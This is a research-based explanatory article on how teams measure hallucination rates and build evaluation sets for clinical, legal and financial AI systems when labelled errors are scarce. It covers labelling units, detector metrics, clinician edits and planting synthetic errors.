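# Scarce hallucination labels in domain-specific AI deployments, and how teams build evaluation sets without them

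## What a hallucination label records and what an evaluation set is for

Language models now draft clinical notes from recorded consultations, answer legal research questions and summarize financial filings. In each job the model works from a source, such as a transcript, a record or a set of documents, and the people who rely on the output assume it is faithful to that source. A hallucination is a statement in the output that the source does not support. To learn how often a system hallucinates, someone has to compare outputs with their sources and record which parts lack support, and these records are called labels. An evaluation set is a collection of sources, outputs and labels. Teams use it to measure the performance of the system or of a detector, which is any automatic method that flags hallucinations.

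Faithfulness is the degree to which the source supports the output, and factuality is whether the output is true, regardless of the source. An output can have one without the other. If a patient misremembers the dose of a drug and a clinical note repeats the wrong figure, the note is faithful but false. If the note adds a true detail that nobody mentioned, it contains a faithfulness hallucination by the definition in *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025).

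Researchers use the word "hallucination" both for output that doesn't match the model's input and for output that doesn't match outside knowledge. Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues (2025), in *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?*, reviewed 64 human evaluations of hallucination and found that comparison with the model's input was by far the most common test. Only seven papers checked outputs against outside knowledge, and for 11 the reviewers could not tell what the annotators had checked against. Some clinical studies use one label for both failures. In *Application of Large Language Models in Complex Clinical Cases*, a recommendation counts as a hallucination if it departs from current clinical guidelines or contradicts the patient's data, so readers can't tell from the resulting rate which kind of failure occurred.

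Many systems that work from documents use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection for passages relevant to a request and adds them to the model's prompt. The model writes its answer from those passages, which are also the source a reviewer checks the answer against.

### One labelled note

The following invented consultation is complete. The patient says, "I've had this dry cough for two weeks, but no fever." The doctor asks about medicines, and the patient answers, "Just ramipril, 5 mg once a day, for blood pressure." The doctor listens to the patient's chest and says, "That's clear, no wheeze. Ramipril can cause a cough like this. Let's stop it, start losartan, 50 mg once a day, and see you again in four weeks."

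A model turns the transcript into this note:

> Two-week history of dry cough, no fever. Takes ramipril 5 mg once daily and has no known drug allergies. Chest clear on auscultation, with no wheeze. Plan: stop ramipril, start losartan 50 mg once daily, and review in four weeks.

Nobody in the room mentioned allergies. A reviewer can record the error at four levels of detail. In the table, a claim is a single statement that a reviewer can check on its own, and a span is a stretch of text.

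| Unit | Size of the note | What the reviewer records | Resulting rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response | 1 note | The note contains a hallucination | 100% |
| Sentence | 4 sentences | Sentence 2 is hallucinated, the other three are supported | 25% |
| Claim | 10 claims | "No known drug allergies" is unsupported, the other nine are supported | 10% |
| Span | 40 words | Words 16 to 19 are hallucinated: "no known drug allergies" | 2.5 spans per 100 words |

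The sentence label marks the correct ramipril dose as wrong along with the allergy line. The claim label avoids that, but the total number of claims depends on how finely the reviewer divides the note. A reviewer who counts each drug's name, dose and frequency separately will find 14 claims in the same note, and the rate falls to 7%.

Real labels often also include a type and a reason. *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) contains nearly 18,000 responses from six models, including an answer to a question about preparing for an ultrasound. One retrieved passage gives 24 to 30 weeks of pregnancy as the best time for pictures, but the model's answer gives 20 to 32. The annotator marked that phrase in the answer, gave it the type "Evident Conflict" and copied both versions as the reason.

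The ultrasound answer contradicts its source, while nothing in the transcript bears on the allergy line. Surveys such as *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) call a contradiction an intrinsic hallucination and an unverifiable addition an extrinsic one. In RAGTruth, Niu and colleagues use the categories "conflict" and "baseless information", each with an evident and a subtle form, and they found baseless information much more often. They label unmentioned content as hallucination even when it may be true, such as a statement that a restaurant takes credit cards, but they tag these cases so that users with looser standards can exclude them. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) gave annotators four labels for each sentence. "Contradicted" and "Not Mentioned" count as unfaithful, and "Supported" and "Supplementary" count as faithful.

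None of these names specifies how far a writer may go beyond the literal words, which matters a great deal in medicine. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026), by Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues at Augnito, a vendor of clinical documentation software, reports a test on notes from 100 consultations. The notes were checked by a model judge, a language model prompted to decide whether the source supports an output. When the judge was told to reject anything not directly stated, it produced a hallucination rate of 35.2%, compared with 10.4% from human annotators. When it was allowed to accept paraphrase and reasonable clinical inference, and was given medical reference material, the rate for the same notes fell to 9.1%. For example, one patient described burning stomach pain and antacid use, and the judge's label for "likely peptic ulcer disease" in the note changed from hallucinated to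 supported.

A vendor has an interest in the lower number. The judge and the humans can also object to different claims even when their averages agree. The looser rule also allows any "standard clinical summary statement" that fits the overall picture. It might well allow "No known drug allergies", and a doctor who trusts that line may not ask about allergies.

### How the unit changes the rate

Labels on small units of text, such as claims, are easy to convert into labels on larger units, such as responses, but the reverse requires rereading the text. *JointCQ* (2025), which presents a method for detecting factual errors, counts a sentence as hallucinated if any claim in it is, and a response as hallucinated if any sentence in it is. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) applies a similar rule to the question-answering portion of RAGTruth, counting a response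 as hallucinated if it contains at least one marked span of any type. Under this rule, 1,706 of 5,767 responses (29.6%) are hallucinated.

Under this rule, longer outputs are more likely to be labelled as hallucinated. If each sentence has a probability *p* of containing a hallucination, and errors are independent, a note of *n* sentences contains at least one with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had clinicians check 12,999 sentences in 450 generated notes and found hallucinations in 191 of them, or 1.47%. The notes averaged 29 sentences, so by this formula about 35% of notes would contain a hallucination. The true share was probably lower because errors clustered. One of the 18 configurations tested produced 54 hallucinations. The same data could be reported to a hospital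 board as "1.5% of sentences" or "perhaps a quarter or a third of notes", which would give very different impressions.

The unit can change which system looks better. *Voice-Based Structured Nursing Documentation Using Automatic Speech Recognition and Large Language Models* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that turns nurses' speech into structured notes, using 327 samples and OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge. When the system worked from human transcripts, the average hallucination rate per note was 2.35%, and 8.56% of notes had at least one hallucination. When it worked from speech-recognition output, the average rate rose to 2.51%, but the share of notes with at least one hallucination fell to 7.95%. These differences are too small to mean much. The paper also defines the average rate inconsistently, as a share of claims in the methods section and as a share of tokens (the word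 fragments that models process) in a table footnote.

RAGTruth shows a larger reversal between counting responses and counting spans. Among its six models, all from 2023, Mistral-7B-Instruct gave the most responses with a hallucination (1,953, against 1,677 for Llama-2-13B), but Llama-2-13B produced more hallucinated spans (3,799 against 3,562). *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for medical summarisation studies, gives a range of 1.47% to 61.6% for published hallucination rates, which is hard to interpret because the rates may count different units. The bottom figure matches the per-sentence rate from Asgari and colleagues, which is not comparable with a per-note rate.

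### Scoring a detector

Suppose a detector reads 1,000 sentences, 20 of which contain a hallucination.

| | Detector flags | Detector does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Supported | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity, called recall in machine learning, is the share of hallucinated sentences that the detector flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. Specificity is the share of supported sentences that it does not flag, here 931 of 980, or 95%. Precision is the share of flagged sentences that are hallucinated, here 16 of 65, or 25%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is 0.38 here.

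On a set of 500 hallucinated and 500 supported sentences, the same detector, with the same sensitivity and specificity, flags 400 of the hallucinated sentences and 25 of the supported ones. Precision rises to 94% and F1 to 0.86 only because the prevalence, the true share of sentences with a hallucination, is higher.

High prevalence raises the F1 of even a detector with no skill. A detector that flags every response has an F1 of 2*p* ÷ (1 + *p*), where *p* is the prevalence. That is 0.04 in the table above and 0.67 on the balanced set. In one RAGTruth task, models describe restaurants and bars from structured data, and 68.6% of the responses contain a hallucination. GPT-4-turbo, prompted to act as a detector, caught every hallucinated response in that task's test portion, with a precision of 64.3% and an F1 of 78.3%, but flagging every response would have done about as well.

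Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, a study of how researchers build and score hallucination benchmarks, conclude that a score belongs to a detector and an evaluation set together. They write the score of detector *d* on benchmark *B* as

S(*d*; *B*) = E[μ(ℓ̂, ℓ)],

the average, over the items in the benchmark, of a metric μ that compares the detector's label ℓ̂ with the reference label ℓ. Before that comparison someone has to convert the detector's output into the benchmark's unit, and the conversion affects the score too. Benchmarks differ in granularity (the unit of labelling), in typology (the label scheme) and in provenance, meaning whether the errors arose naturally, or researchers provoked them or planted them. A change in any of these can move S while *d* stays exactly as it was.

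In the earlier allergy line, suppose the annotator marked "no known drug allergies" and a detector flagged only "drug allergies". The detector scores 1.00 at the sentence level. By word overlap, its precision is 2 of 2 and its recall is 2 of 4, for an F1 of 0.67. A metric that requires identical boundaries gives 0. Belikova and Rykov show a similar case in which one prediction scores anywhere from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether annotators mark characters, words, entities or sentences and on the metric paired with each.

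That single example shows how far scores can move, but not how far they usually do. Results on RAGTruth suggest that large gaps are common. A detector that Niu and colleagues trained on RAGTruth had an F1 score of 78.7% for identifying bad responses and 52.7% for locating the bad spans. GPT-4-turbo scored 63.4% and 28.3% on the same two tasks.

Reviewers disagree about where an error begins and ends, and the effect of that disagreement on a score depends on the metric. Belikova and Rykov took 154 English examples from Mu-SHROOM, a set that preserves each annotator's marks, and scored one annotator's spans as if they were a detector's predictions. The exact-boundary F1 was 0.288 against the text that a majority of the other annotators had marked, but 0.071 against all the text that at least one of them had marked. Their own metric, which gives credit when a predicted span lies wholly inside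 a marked region, rose from 0.410 to 0.750. They acknowledge that a detector can get a perfect score on this metric by flagging one character in each region.

Label schemes can also conflict. *JointCQ* treats a claim that it cannot verify as not hallucinated, whereas RAGTruth's annotators mark content that the source does not mention as hallucinated. A detector that correctly follows one scheme would therefore lose points under the other.

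### Three uses of an evaluation set

Teams use evaluation sets to estimate how often a deployed system hallucinates, to test a detector, and to compare two versions of a system. A set that works for one purpose can be useless for another.

Estimating the deployed rate requires a representative sample, drawn at random from the outputs the system produces. The mix matters because rates vary widely even within a single corpus. In RAGTruth, 29.1% of question-answering responses contain a hallucination, compared with 68.6% of descriptions of restaurants and bars. Within question answering, the rate ranges from 4.4% for GPT-4 to 51.2% for Llama-2-7B. Chen and colleagues deliberately gave up representativeness when they built their benchmark, TRIVIA+. They put questions to a large commercial model and kept those where its answer shared almost no wording with the reference answer, because they expected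 such answers to be wrong more often. The finished set is 35% hallucinated. This was a sensible use of scarce annotator time for testing detectors, but the 35% does not indicate how often any system hallucinates in ordinary use.

Testing a detector requires enough errors of each kind, and a random sample rarely contains them. Asgari and colleagues sorted their 191 hallucinated sentences into 82 fabrications, 56 errors of negation, 33 of context and 20 of causality. At the rates in that study, 1,000 random sentences would contain about 15 hallucinations, one or two of them causal. With two examples, measured sensitivity to causal errors can only be 0, 50 or 100%. Measuring each kind separately is useful because an average can hide the kinds a detector mostly misses. The detector trained on RAGTruth recovered 55.8% of the text that annotators had marked as evident baseless information, but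 only 2.5% of the text marked as subtle conflict. Adding extra errors to a test set fixes the shortage but makes precision and F1 artificial. Sensitivity and specificity are less affected, as long as the sentences in the set resemble those the detector will be used on.

Two versions need to be compared on the same inputs, because otherwise one may get easier consultations. Asgari and colleagues ran all 18 of their configurations on sets of 25 primary-care transcripts from a single dataset and compared the notes document by document. One prompt change cut major hallucinations, those that could alter diagnosis or treatment, from 4 to 1. They report this as a 75% reduction, but a difference of three errors could be chance. When they instead had the model extract a list of facts before writing the note, major hallucinations rose from 4 to 25, which is much harder to explain by chance. A team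 can reuse the transcripts for the next version but not the labels, because each label applies to one output and a new prompt produces new outputs. The clinicians therefore had 25 new notes to check for every configuration.

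## Why production text has no labels, and what signals the records hold instead

The clinicians who checked those notes were taking part in a study, and their job was to record what they found. A doctor who signs a generated note after a consultation may do much of the same checking from memory, without recording it. The record system keeps the draft, the signed note and the time of signing. It has no field for which sentences the doctor compared with the conversation, so a sentence the doctor verified looks the same as one the doctor skimmed.

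Labelling the text afterwards requires the source, which the logs often lack. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation*, compared 200 AI-drafted notes at the University of California, Irvine with the versions that clinicians signed. They had no audio of the consultations, so they could not tell why a clinician had changed a passage. If a retrieval-augmented system logs the question and the answer but not the retrieved passages, a reviewer can run the search again, but the collection may have changed by then. An answer that looks unsupported may have been based on a page that someone has since deleted.

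Even complete logs are hard to share. Guo and colleagues did all their processing in computing environments that comply with US health privacy law, and they cannot publish the notes because these contain patient information. De-identified public records also come with conditions. In *Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models*, Bednarczyk, Reichenpfader and colleagues (2025) reviewed 30 studies, half of which used MIMIC, a collection of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. They note that the MIMIC data agreement prohibits passing the records to third-party AI services such as OpenAI's programming interface. A team therefore can't send MIMIC notes to an outside commercial model for labelling. Law firms and banks owe their clients confidentiality, so using outside annotators is a problem for them too.

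### Reader time and rare errors

Having clinicians label notes is expensive. *For the record*, a review of AI documentation in dentistry and wider healthcare, reports that clinicians took a mean of 4.5 minutes to edit one draft note in simulation. Labelling should take longer, because the clinician also has to read the transcript and record a verdict on each sentence. The table uses 4.5 minutes as an optimistic figure, with the rates and note length from the study by Asgari and colleagues (1.47% of sentences hallucinated, 29 sentences per note).

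| Hallucinations wanted | Sentences to read | Notes to read | Hours for one reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 of any kind | about 1,000 | 35 | 2.6 |
| 100 of any kind | about 6,800 | 235 | 18 |
| 100 errors of causality | about 65,000 | 2,240 | 168 |

*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* asks for at least two independent experts per review, which doubles the hours.

These are averages, and individual samples will vary. If errors are independent, the number of hallucinations in *n* random sentences has mean *np* and standard deviation √(*np*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the prevalence. For 1,000 sentences that gives 14.7 and 3.8, so most samples would contain between 7 and 22. Errors of causality occur in 0.15% of sentences, so the chance that 1,000 random sentences contain none is (1 − 0.0015)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in five. Real errors cluster in particular notes, which makes the counts vary even more.

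Researchers rarely read that much. In the review by Bednarczyk and colleagues, 18 studies gave a sample size for human evaluation. Ten of them used between 2 and 50 documents, and only two used more than 100. For *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of about 42,000 pairs of correct and hallucinated samples, using planted errors instead of natural ones. They write that natural hallucinations are infrequent, unpredictable, different from model to model, and expensive to annotate.

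### Labels from an earlier model or another task

Labels go out of date when a team changes its model or prompt. *Trial Files* is a newsletter that uses a language model to summarize clinical trials from their abstracts. Zorcic, Bartsch and colleagues (2026) report in *Trial Files* that the service ran on three OpenAI models in succession between June 2023 and February 2025. The prompt changed as well. Summaries gave the correct sample size 44.8% of the time with the prompt "Summarize this abstract" and 85.4% of the time with a detailed prompt. Labels on the early summaries describe a system that is no longer in use. The team later checked 30 new summaries from September and October 2025.

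Public datasets have labels, but the datasets cover other kinds of work. Of the 30 studies that Bednarczyk and colleagues reviewed, 17 summarized radiology reports and 15 used intensive-care data, which is a poor match for a family doctor's consultations. The reviewers ask whether clinical need or data availability determines what gets studied.

A detector trained on borrowed data can also reproduce that data's hallucination rate. *SHAM-Bench* (2026) examines two detectors, one trained on RAGTruth and one on PsiloQA, a question-answering set in which 96% of the training examples contain hallucinations. The PsiloQA detector flagged too much on question-answering data with few hallucinations. In summarization, the RAGTruth detector predicted low hallucination rates whatever the test data contained, because most of its training summaries had low rates. A hospital that used both detectors to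 estimate the hallucination rate in its notes might get two very different estimates and be unable to rely on either.

Hallucination rates on public test sets don't indicate the rate in production either. In *HalluScan* (2026), which uses "hallucination" to mean factual error, compact models had a rate of 2.5% on multiple-choice commonsense questions and 93% on questions designed to make models answer wrongly.

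### The spread of published medical rates

*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* reports hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6% for medical summarization. That range is too wide to give a team without labels a reasonable guess at its own rate before it collects data. To find 100 hallucinations, the team would plan to read about 6,800 units of text at the lowest rate and 160 at the highest.

The origin of the range is also unclear. The checklist attributes it to a review by Bednarczyk and colleagues, but the main text of that review gives no hallucination rates. The review does cite a study by Asgari and colleagues whose per-sentence rate matches the lower end of the range. However, it cites that study for a risk assessment method and does not include it among the 30 studies reviewed.

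The individual results in the table show why the range is so wide. In one study, *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* (Eminovic, Lindholz and colleagues, 2025), radiologists checked summaries of 100 German reports on mechanical thrombectomy, the removal of a clot from an artery in the brain.

| Study | Text | Unit | Share with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
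| Asgari and colleagues | Notes from primary-care consultations | Sentence | 1.47% |
| Zorcic and colleagues | Summaries of trial abstracts | Summary | 4.2% (4 of 96) |
| Su and colleagues | Nursing notes from human transcripts | Note | 8.56% |
| Eminovic and colleagues | Summaries of thrombectomy reports | Summary | 23 to 25%, depending on the model |

The first row's estimated rate per note is about as high as the last row's, or higher, even though the first row looks far better. The systems also differ. Eminovic and colleagues used small open models, compressed to save memory, that were well behind the best models of the time.

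Definitions of hallucination account for more of the spread. In *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer*, one call mentioned a patient's altered mental state and history of cirrhosis, and the summary added hepatic encephalopathy, the diagnosis that links them. Raters labelled this a hallucination because nobody on the call had said it, though they did not report such inferences as inaccurate. The same summary might well pass under a rule that accepts reasonable clinical inference.

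The amount a model writes also affects its hallucination count. *A pilot feasibility study comparing large language models in extracting key information* found four hallucinations in summaries of intensive-care records, all from GPT-4. ChatGPT and Llama 2 had none, but their summaries were less comprehensive and contained fewer statements that could be wrong. A hospital choosing a system by hallucination count would have picked one of the two that left more out.

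A new deployment has its own model, prompt, source, unit and labelling rule, and changing any of them could change the hallucination rate by a large factor. Almost any rate the team might find would be consistent with the published range.

### Learning from correct examples alone

An archive of signed notes is mostly correct text. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) prove in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* that, in an idealized setting, a detector usually can't learn to recognize errors from correct text alone. They define a hallucination as a false statement, so their result is about factuality.

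They imagine a countable list of possible worlds, each defined by the set of statements that are true in it. One of these sets, *K*, is the real one, but the detector is not told which. An adversary gives the detector true statements one at a time, in any order and possibly with repeats, but must eventually include every true statement. The detector can also query whether a given statement belongs to a given world, and whether the model under test can produce it. Let *G* be the set of all statements the model can produce. After each step, the detector outputs a verdict on whether *G* ⊆ *K*, meaning that every statement in *G* is true. The detector succeeds if its verdicts are all correct from some finite step onward.

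Karbasi and colleagues show that such a detector exists exactly when one can work out from the same examples which world is the real one, a task computer scientists call identification in the limit. Dana Angluin established in 1980 which collections of worlds allow it, and very few do.

A small example shows the obstacle. The statements are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In world *n* only the first *n* statements are true, and in one other world all of them are. The model under test can produce every statement. The adversary first shows the detector statement 1 over and over. In world 1 the model hallucinates, because it can produce false statements, so a successful detector must eventually report hallucination. The adversary then adds statement 2 and repeats 1 and 2 until the detector reports hallucination again, then adds 3, and so on forever. Every statement is eventually shown, so all of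 them are true. The model never hallucinated, but the detector wrongly reported hallucination infinitely many times.

The paper's example, in which each world consists of the multiples of some number, is mistaken. The greatest common divisor of the numbers seen so far eventually equals the number that defines the correct world, so detection is possible in that case. The proofs do not depend on the example.

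Labelled errors make detection possible for every countable collection of worlds. If every statement, true or false, eventually arrives with a correct label, the detector can check whether the model can produce any of the statements labelled false, and declare that the model hallucinates as soon as it finds one.

The second result is close to looking up answers in a complete list, which no organisation has. Both proofs assume unlimited computation, no prompts and examples without mistakes, and they count a model as hallucinating if it can produce even one false statement. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled errors a detector needs. A hospital's problem is also easier in one important way, because its detector can compare the text with its source. The theorem does not rule out building a useful detector of that kind without any labelled errors, but it suggests that adding more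 correct notes to the archive is a poor substitute for finding some incorrect ones.

### Edits between the draft and the signed version

Users' edits are the most plentiful evidence of errors. Software can align a draft with its signed version and mark every insertion, deletion and replacement. Guo and colleagues did this word by word for their 200 notes, which they had chosen because clinicians had edited them, and found 1,804 changes. They grouped these changes into 713 "edit units", each made up of whole sentences. The simplest labelling rule would count a deleted or replaced statement as hallucinated and everything else as supported.

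The rule works for some of the edits described in a companion paper, *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (2026), for which the same group interviewed 30 clinicians. Some clinicians described removing a spouse's transplant history that the draft had given to the patient, or a discussion of someone else's chemotherapy orders that was included because a nurse had come into the room to ask about them. Comparing the draft with the edited note would label these passages correctly.

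Many edits have nothing to do with hallucination. Insertions made up 31% of the changes, and an insertion usually supplies something the draft left out, as when "cramping" became "cramping at night". One clinician replaced "Lexapro" with "escitalopram", the generic name for the same drug. A rule that counts every edit as an error would record this as a medication error. Guo and colleagues report that 40.0% of edit units touched on orders for tests and procedures, and 27.3% on medication, but these figures describe the subject of the edit, and the researchers did not check whether the draft had been wrong.

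Changes in certainty are especially hard to interpret. Clinicians often changed "due to" to "likely due to". In the interviews, one clinician complained that the software turned a spoken "possibly" into a definite statement, which is a hallucination by any strict definition. Another described writing "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus" as legal protection. Adding a hedge can therefore either correct an unfaithful draft or change a faithful one, and reviewers need the audio to know which happened.

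Accuracy was the least common reason clinicians gave for editing. It came up in 17 of the 30 interviews, compared with 25 for specialty detail, 25 for billing and legal requirements, and 26 for professional style. These are counts of people, so they do not give the share of edits made for each reason, but they suggest that edits should not be treated as corrections.

Editing habits also vary widely. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, a report on a pilot, gives the share of words that physicians changed. The median was 9.0% per note, but averages for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. The median was 8.3% in family practice and 34.4% in otolaryngology. If a dashboard used edits to estimate the hallucination rate, the reported rate could rise just because a surgeon who edits heavily had joined the pilot.

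If clinicians change 9% of sentences, 1.47% of sentences are hallucinated, and the clinicians catch every one, then labeling every changed sentence a hallucination has a precision of about 16%. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different systems. The 9% figure also measures changed words, which could be spread across far more than 9% of sentences, and that would lower the precision.

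Clinicians do not catch every error. In the pilot, 14.9% of notes went into the record with no edits, and nothing distinguishes a perfect draft from one that nobody read. *For the record* cites a study of notes made by speech recognition in which human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. The remaining errors are in signed notes, so the simple rule labels them as supported.

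Some drafts have no signed version to compare them with. The pilot's vendor supplied the edit measure for only 960 of 7,545 notes. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* reports that 13,400 of 17,780 recording sessions in a network of emergency departments led to a signed AI note. If clinicians abandoned some of the other drafts because the drafts were bad, the worst output is missing from the edit data.

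Edits are more useful for finding passages to review than as labels. A reader who checks deleted and replaced statements against the transcript will probably find hallucinations faster than one who checks random text. The resulting set of real errors can help test a detector, but it can't give the hallucination rate in deployment, and it contains none of the errors that clinicians overlook.

### Ratings and complaints

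Thumbs-down ratings and complaints are easier to collect than comparisons of drafts, but they provide much less information. To turn a complaint into a label, someone has to find the passage the user objected to and check it against the source. A low rating with no comment does not identify a passage.

Users tend to report errors that look strange. *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, an account of AI documentation in a Dutch-speaking clinic, mentions two obvious ones. In one draft, the stomach drug pantoprazole became "plantenzorg", or plant care, and in another, the heart drug nebivolol became a statement that the patient was having no fun. The clinic also caught the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy", which had no place in a cardiologist's note but might have looked normal in an oncologist's. A wrong but plausible dose is even harder to notice, and a patient or manager who never sees the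 source cannot notice it at all.

High ratings are therefore weak evidence of faithfulness. Zorcic and colleagues surveyed the readers of *Trial Files*, and 43 replied, about 7% of subscribers. They rated the newsletter 4.7 out of 5 on average, and nobody gave it less than 4. In the separate accuracy check, 4 of 96 summaries contained information that was not in the abstract. A clinician reviewed every summary before it went out, so the subscribers may never have seen such errors. But they were rating how useful the newsletter was, and most would have had no reason to check the summaries against the abstracts.

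Many complaints are also about faithful text. A patient may object to a note that accurately records an embarrassing remark, and a lawyer may dislike a correct answer because it is bad for the client. Other users complain about length or missing content. The number of complaints also depends on how easy it is to complain and whether users think anyone reads them, so a fall in complaints after an update can mean that the system improved or that users gave up on complaining.

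### Figures that can be reconciled

Software can check numbers and other structured facts by extracting each value from the output, finding the matching field in a table or database, and flagging any difference. A reader made the same kind of comparison by hand for seven fields in the 30 later summaries from *Trial Files*. The sample size disagreed with the abstract in one summary (3.3%) and the comparison group disagreed in two (6.7%), while the patient population and the intervention always matched.

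In some domains, such fields cover many of the errors. In the thrombectomy summaries that Eminovic and colleagues checked, about three-quarters of the hallucinations gave the wrong vessel or the wrong side of the body. A hospital that records the vessel and side of each procedure as structured data could flag many of these without a radiologist. This approach can't check details that were never recorded. Seventeen of the 100 reports, for example, gave no score for how well blood flow had returned, so the score in the summary could not be checked against them.

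A mismatch means that two records disagree, but the database may not be the source the model wrote from. If the pharmacy record for the ramipril patient says 10 mg, the check flags the note even though it is faithful to its source. If the model had written 10 mg by mistake, the check would have passed it. The flag may be very useful to the doctor, but as a label it measures factuality rather than faithfulness. Most AI documentation tools cannot run such a check because, as Guo and colleagues point out, they have no direct access to the patient's chart.

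Financial text has the advantage that its source often includes the table. Suppose a filing lists revenue of $4,182 million and attributes the increase to an acquisition. A summary that says "revenue rose to $4.2 billion because of higher prices" would pass a check on the number even though the reason is invented. An exact-match rule would do worse, since it would flag the harmless rounding and still miss the invented reason. Restated results also cause false alarms, because the model may correctly copy last year's figure from an old filing after the company has revised it in the database.

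### Citations that can be looked up

Legal and scientific citations are even simpler to test, because software only has to check whether the cited work exists. It can extract the case name, court and year, or the title and authors, and search an index for them. If nothing matches, the citation is probably invented. It could also be a real work with a mistyped page number, or an unpublished decision missing from the index, so a person has to review the citations that have no match.

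A lookup that confirms a cited case exists will still pass a real case cited for a rule that the case rejects. Catching that error requires an expert to read the decision, which is expensive. For a retrieval-augmented research tool, a stricter check that needs no expert is whether the cited case appears anywhere in the passages the tool retrieved. If it doesn't, the citation is unfaithful to the source even when the case is real. This check requires a log of the retrieved passages.

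Court records contain some labels of this kind that others have already produced. Qiu and colleagues include legal documents among their examples of real-world harm from hallucination, and cite a 2023 ruling from the federal court in Manhattan, *Mata v. Avianca*. A passenger's lawyers had filed a brief that cited decisions ChatGPT had invented. The airline's lawyers searched for the decisions and could not find them, and the judge fined the passenger's lawyers $5,000. The label is about as reliable as labels get, because the airline's lawyers had every incentive to check the citations and a judge confirmed what they found.

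Such rulings are almost useless for estimating how often models err. They cover only the fabrications that somebody caught and a judge wrote about, and nobody counts the AI-drafted filings that contained no invented cases. A rise in rulings could come from worse models, more use, or more suspicious judges. Lawyers may also have asked a general chatbot without giving it any documents, in which case there is no source and the error is one of factuality. A firm can still use the rulings to test its citation checker, but they will mostly lack examples of real cases that a brief misdescribed, because looking up a citation does not catch those.

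## Planting errors in correct text

A team whose records contain too few errors can make synthetic ones. It takes a text it believes is faithful to its source, changes one detail so that the source no longer supports it, and writes down the change. The team then knows where the error is and what kind it is, so nobody has to search for it.

The method predates today's chatbots. According to *Fact over Fiction* (2026), Zhou and colleagues applied it in 2021 to machine translation, where labelled errors were also scarce. They corrupted good sentences and used BART, a model trained to repair damaged text, to rebuild them as fluent sentences with a different meaning. This gave them enough data to train a detector that labels each word. In 2023, Li and colleagues published HaluEval, an early large collection for language models. Its 5,000 user queries and 30,000 task-specific samples were produced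 partly by models and partly by human annotators. Later methods give teams more control over the type of error, and most do more to check that each edit worked.

### One note, step by step

The invented ramipril consultation can illustrate the whole procedure. The first step is to collect outputs that are believed to be faithful. A reviewer compares the generated note with the transcript and deletes the unsupported words "no known drug allergies", which leaves this text:

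> Two-week history of dry cough, no fever. Takes ramipril 5 mg once daily. Chest clear on auscultation, with no wheeze. Plan: stop ramipril, start losartan 50 mg once daily, and review in four weeks.

Next the team chooses error types that matter in its domain. For clinical notes these might be a wrong dose, a lost negation, an invented finding and a wrong cause. A law firm would probably choose errors in dates, parties and obligations. Qiu and colleagues chose theirs using model-written text whose individual facts had already been checked, calculating how often each kind of name or number appeared in a false statement. Numbers and dates had high rates, so they made altered numbers one of their three error types. The other two were facts attached to the wrong person or place, and invented details.

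The team then has a model plant one error in the note. The model receives the note, a definition of the error type, a few examples and an instruction to change only one span. For a wrong dose, it might write "Takes ramipril 10 mg once daily." Because each note has only one planted error, the team knows which type the detector missed when it fails to flag a note.

The fourth step is to record the change. For this note, the record would hold the original span ("5 mg", words 10 and 11), the new span ("10 mg"), the error type and the name of the model that planted the error. Software can find the span by comparing the two versions word by word, which is safer than relying on the model's description of its edit because that description may omit other changes.

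Many edits fail, so the team usually requests several candidates and filters them. Five attempts at a dosing error might look like this:

| Candidate | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Takes ramipril 10 mg once daily." | Keep | The patient said 5 mg |
| "Takes ramipril 5 mg every day." | Reject | Same meaning as the original |
| "Takes ramipril 5 mg twice daily." | Keep | The patient said once a day |
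| "Takes ramipril 10 mg once daily", with losartan also raised to 100 mg | Reject | Two errors |
| "Takes an ACE inhibitor once daily." | Reject | Vaguer, but true, since ramipril is an ACE inhibitor |

The team keeps the unaltered note as the negative example. It differs from the altered note by one number, so a detector can't separate the two by length, topic or style. To plant a negation error, such as changing "no fever" to "fever", the team starts again from the unaltered note.

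### Swapping details by rule

The cheapest way to plant errors is with a fixed rule, which costs almost nothing per edit. Software can find every dose and double it, delete the word "no" before a symptom, or move a contract's end date by a year. This also gives the exact span of each error.

However, a rule can plant implausible errors. One that multiplies doses by ten would change "ramipril 5 mg" to "ramipril 50 mg", far above the usual maximum. A detector with some medical knowledge could flag that without reading the transcript, so the test wouldn't show whether the detector compares notes with their sources.

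Swapped names cause a similar problem. If a rule replaces only the first "ramipril" with "amlodipine", the plan still contains "stop ramipril" and the note contradicts itself. Replacing both mentions makes the note consistent but creates two altered spans. Qiu and colleagues faced this problem when they planted errors in the logs of AI agents, which record a model's plans, its use of software tools and the results. They altered one turn in each log and updated the later turns to fit.

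### Prompting a model to plant the error

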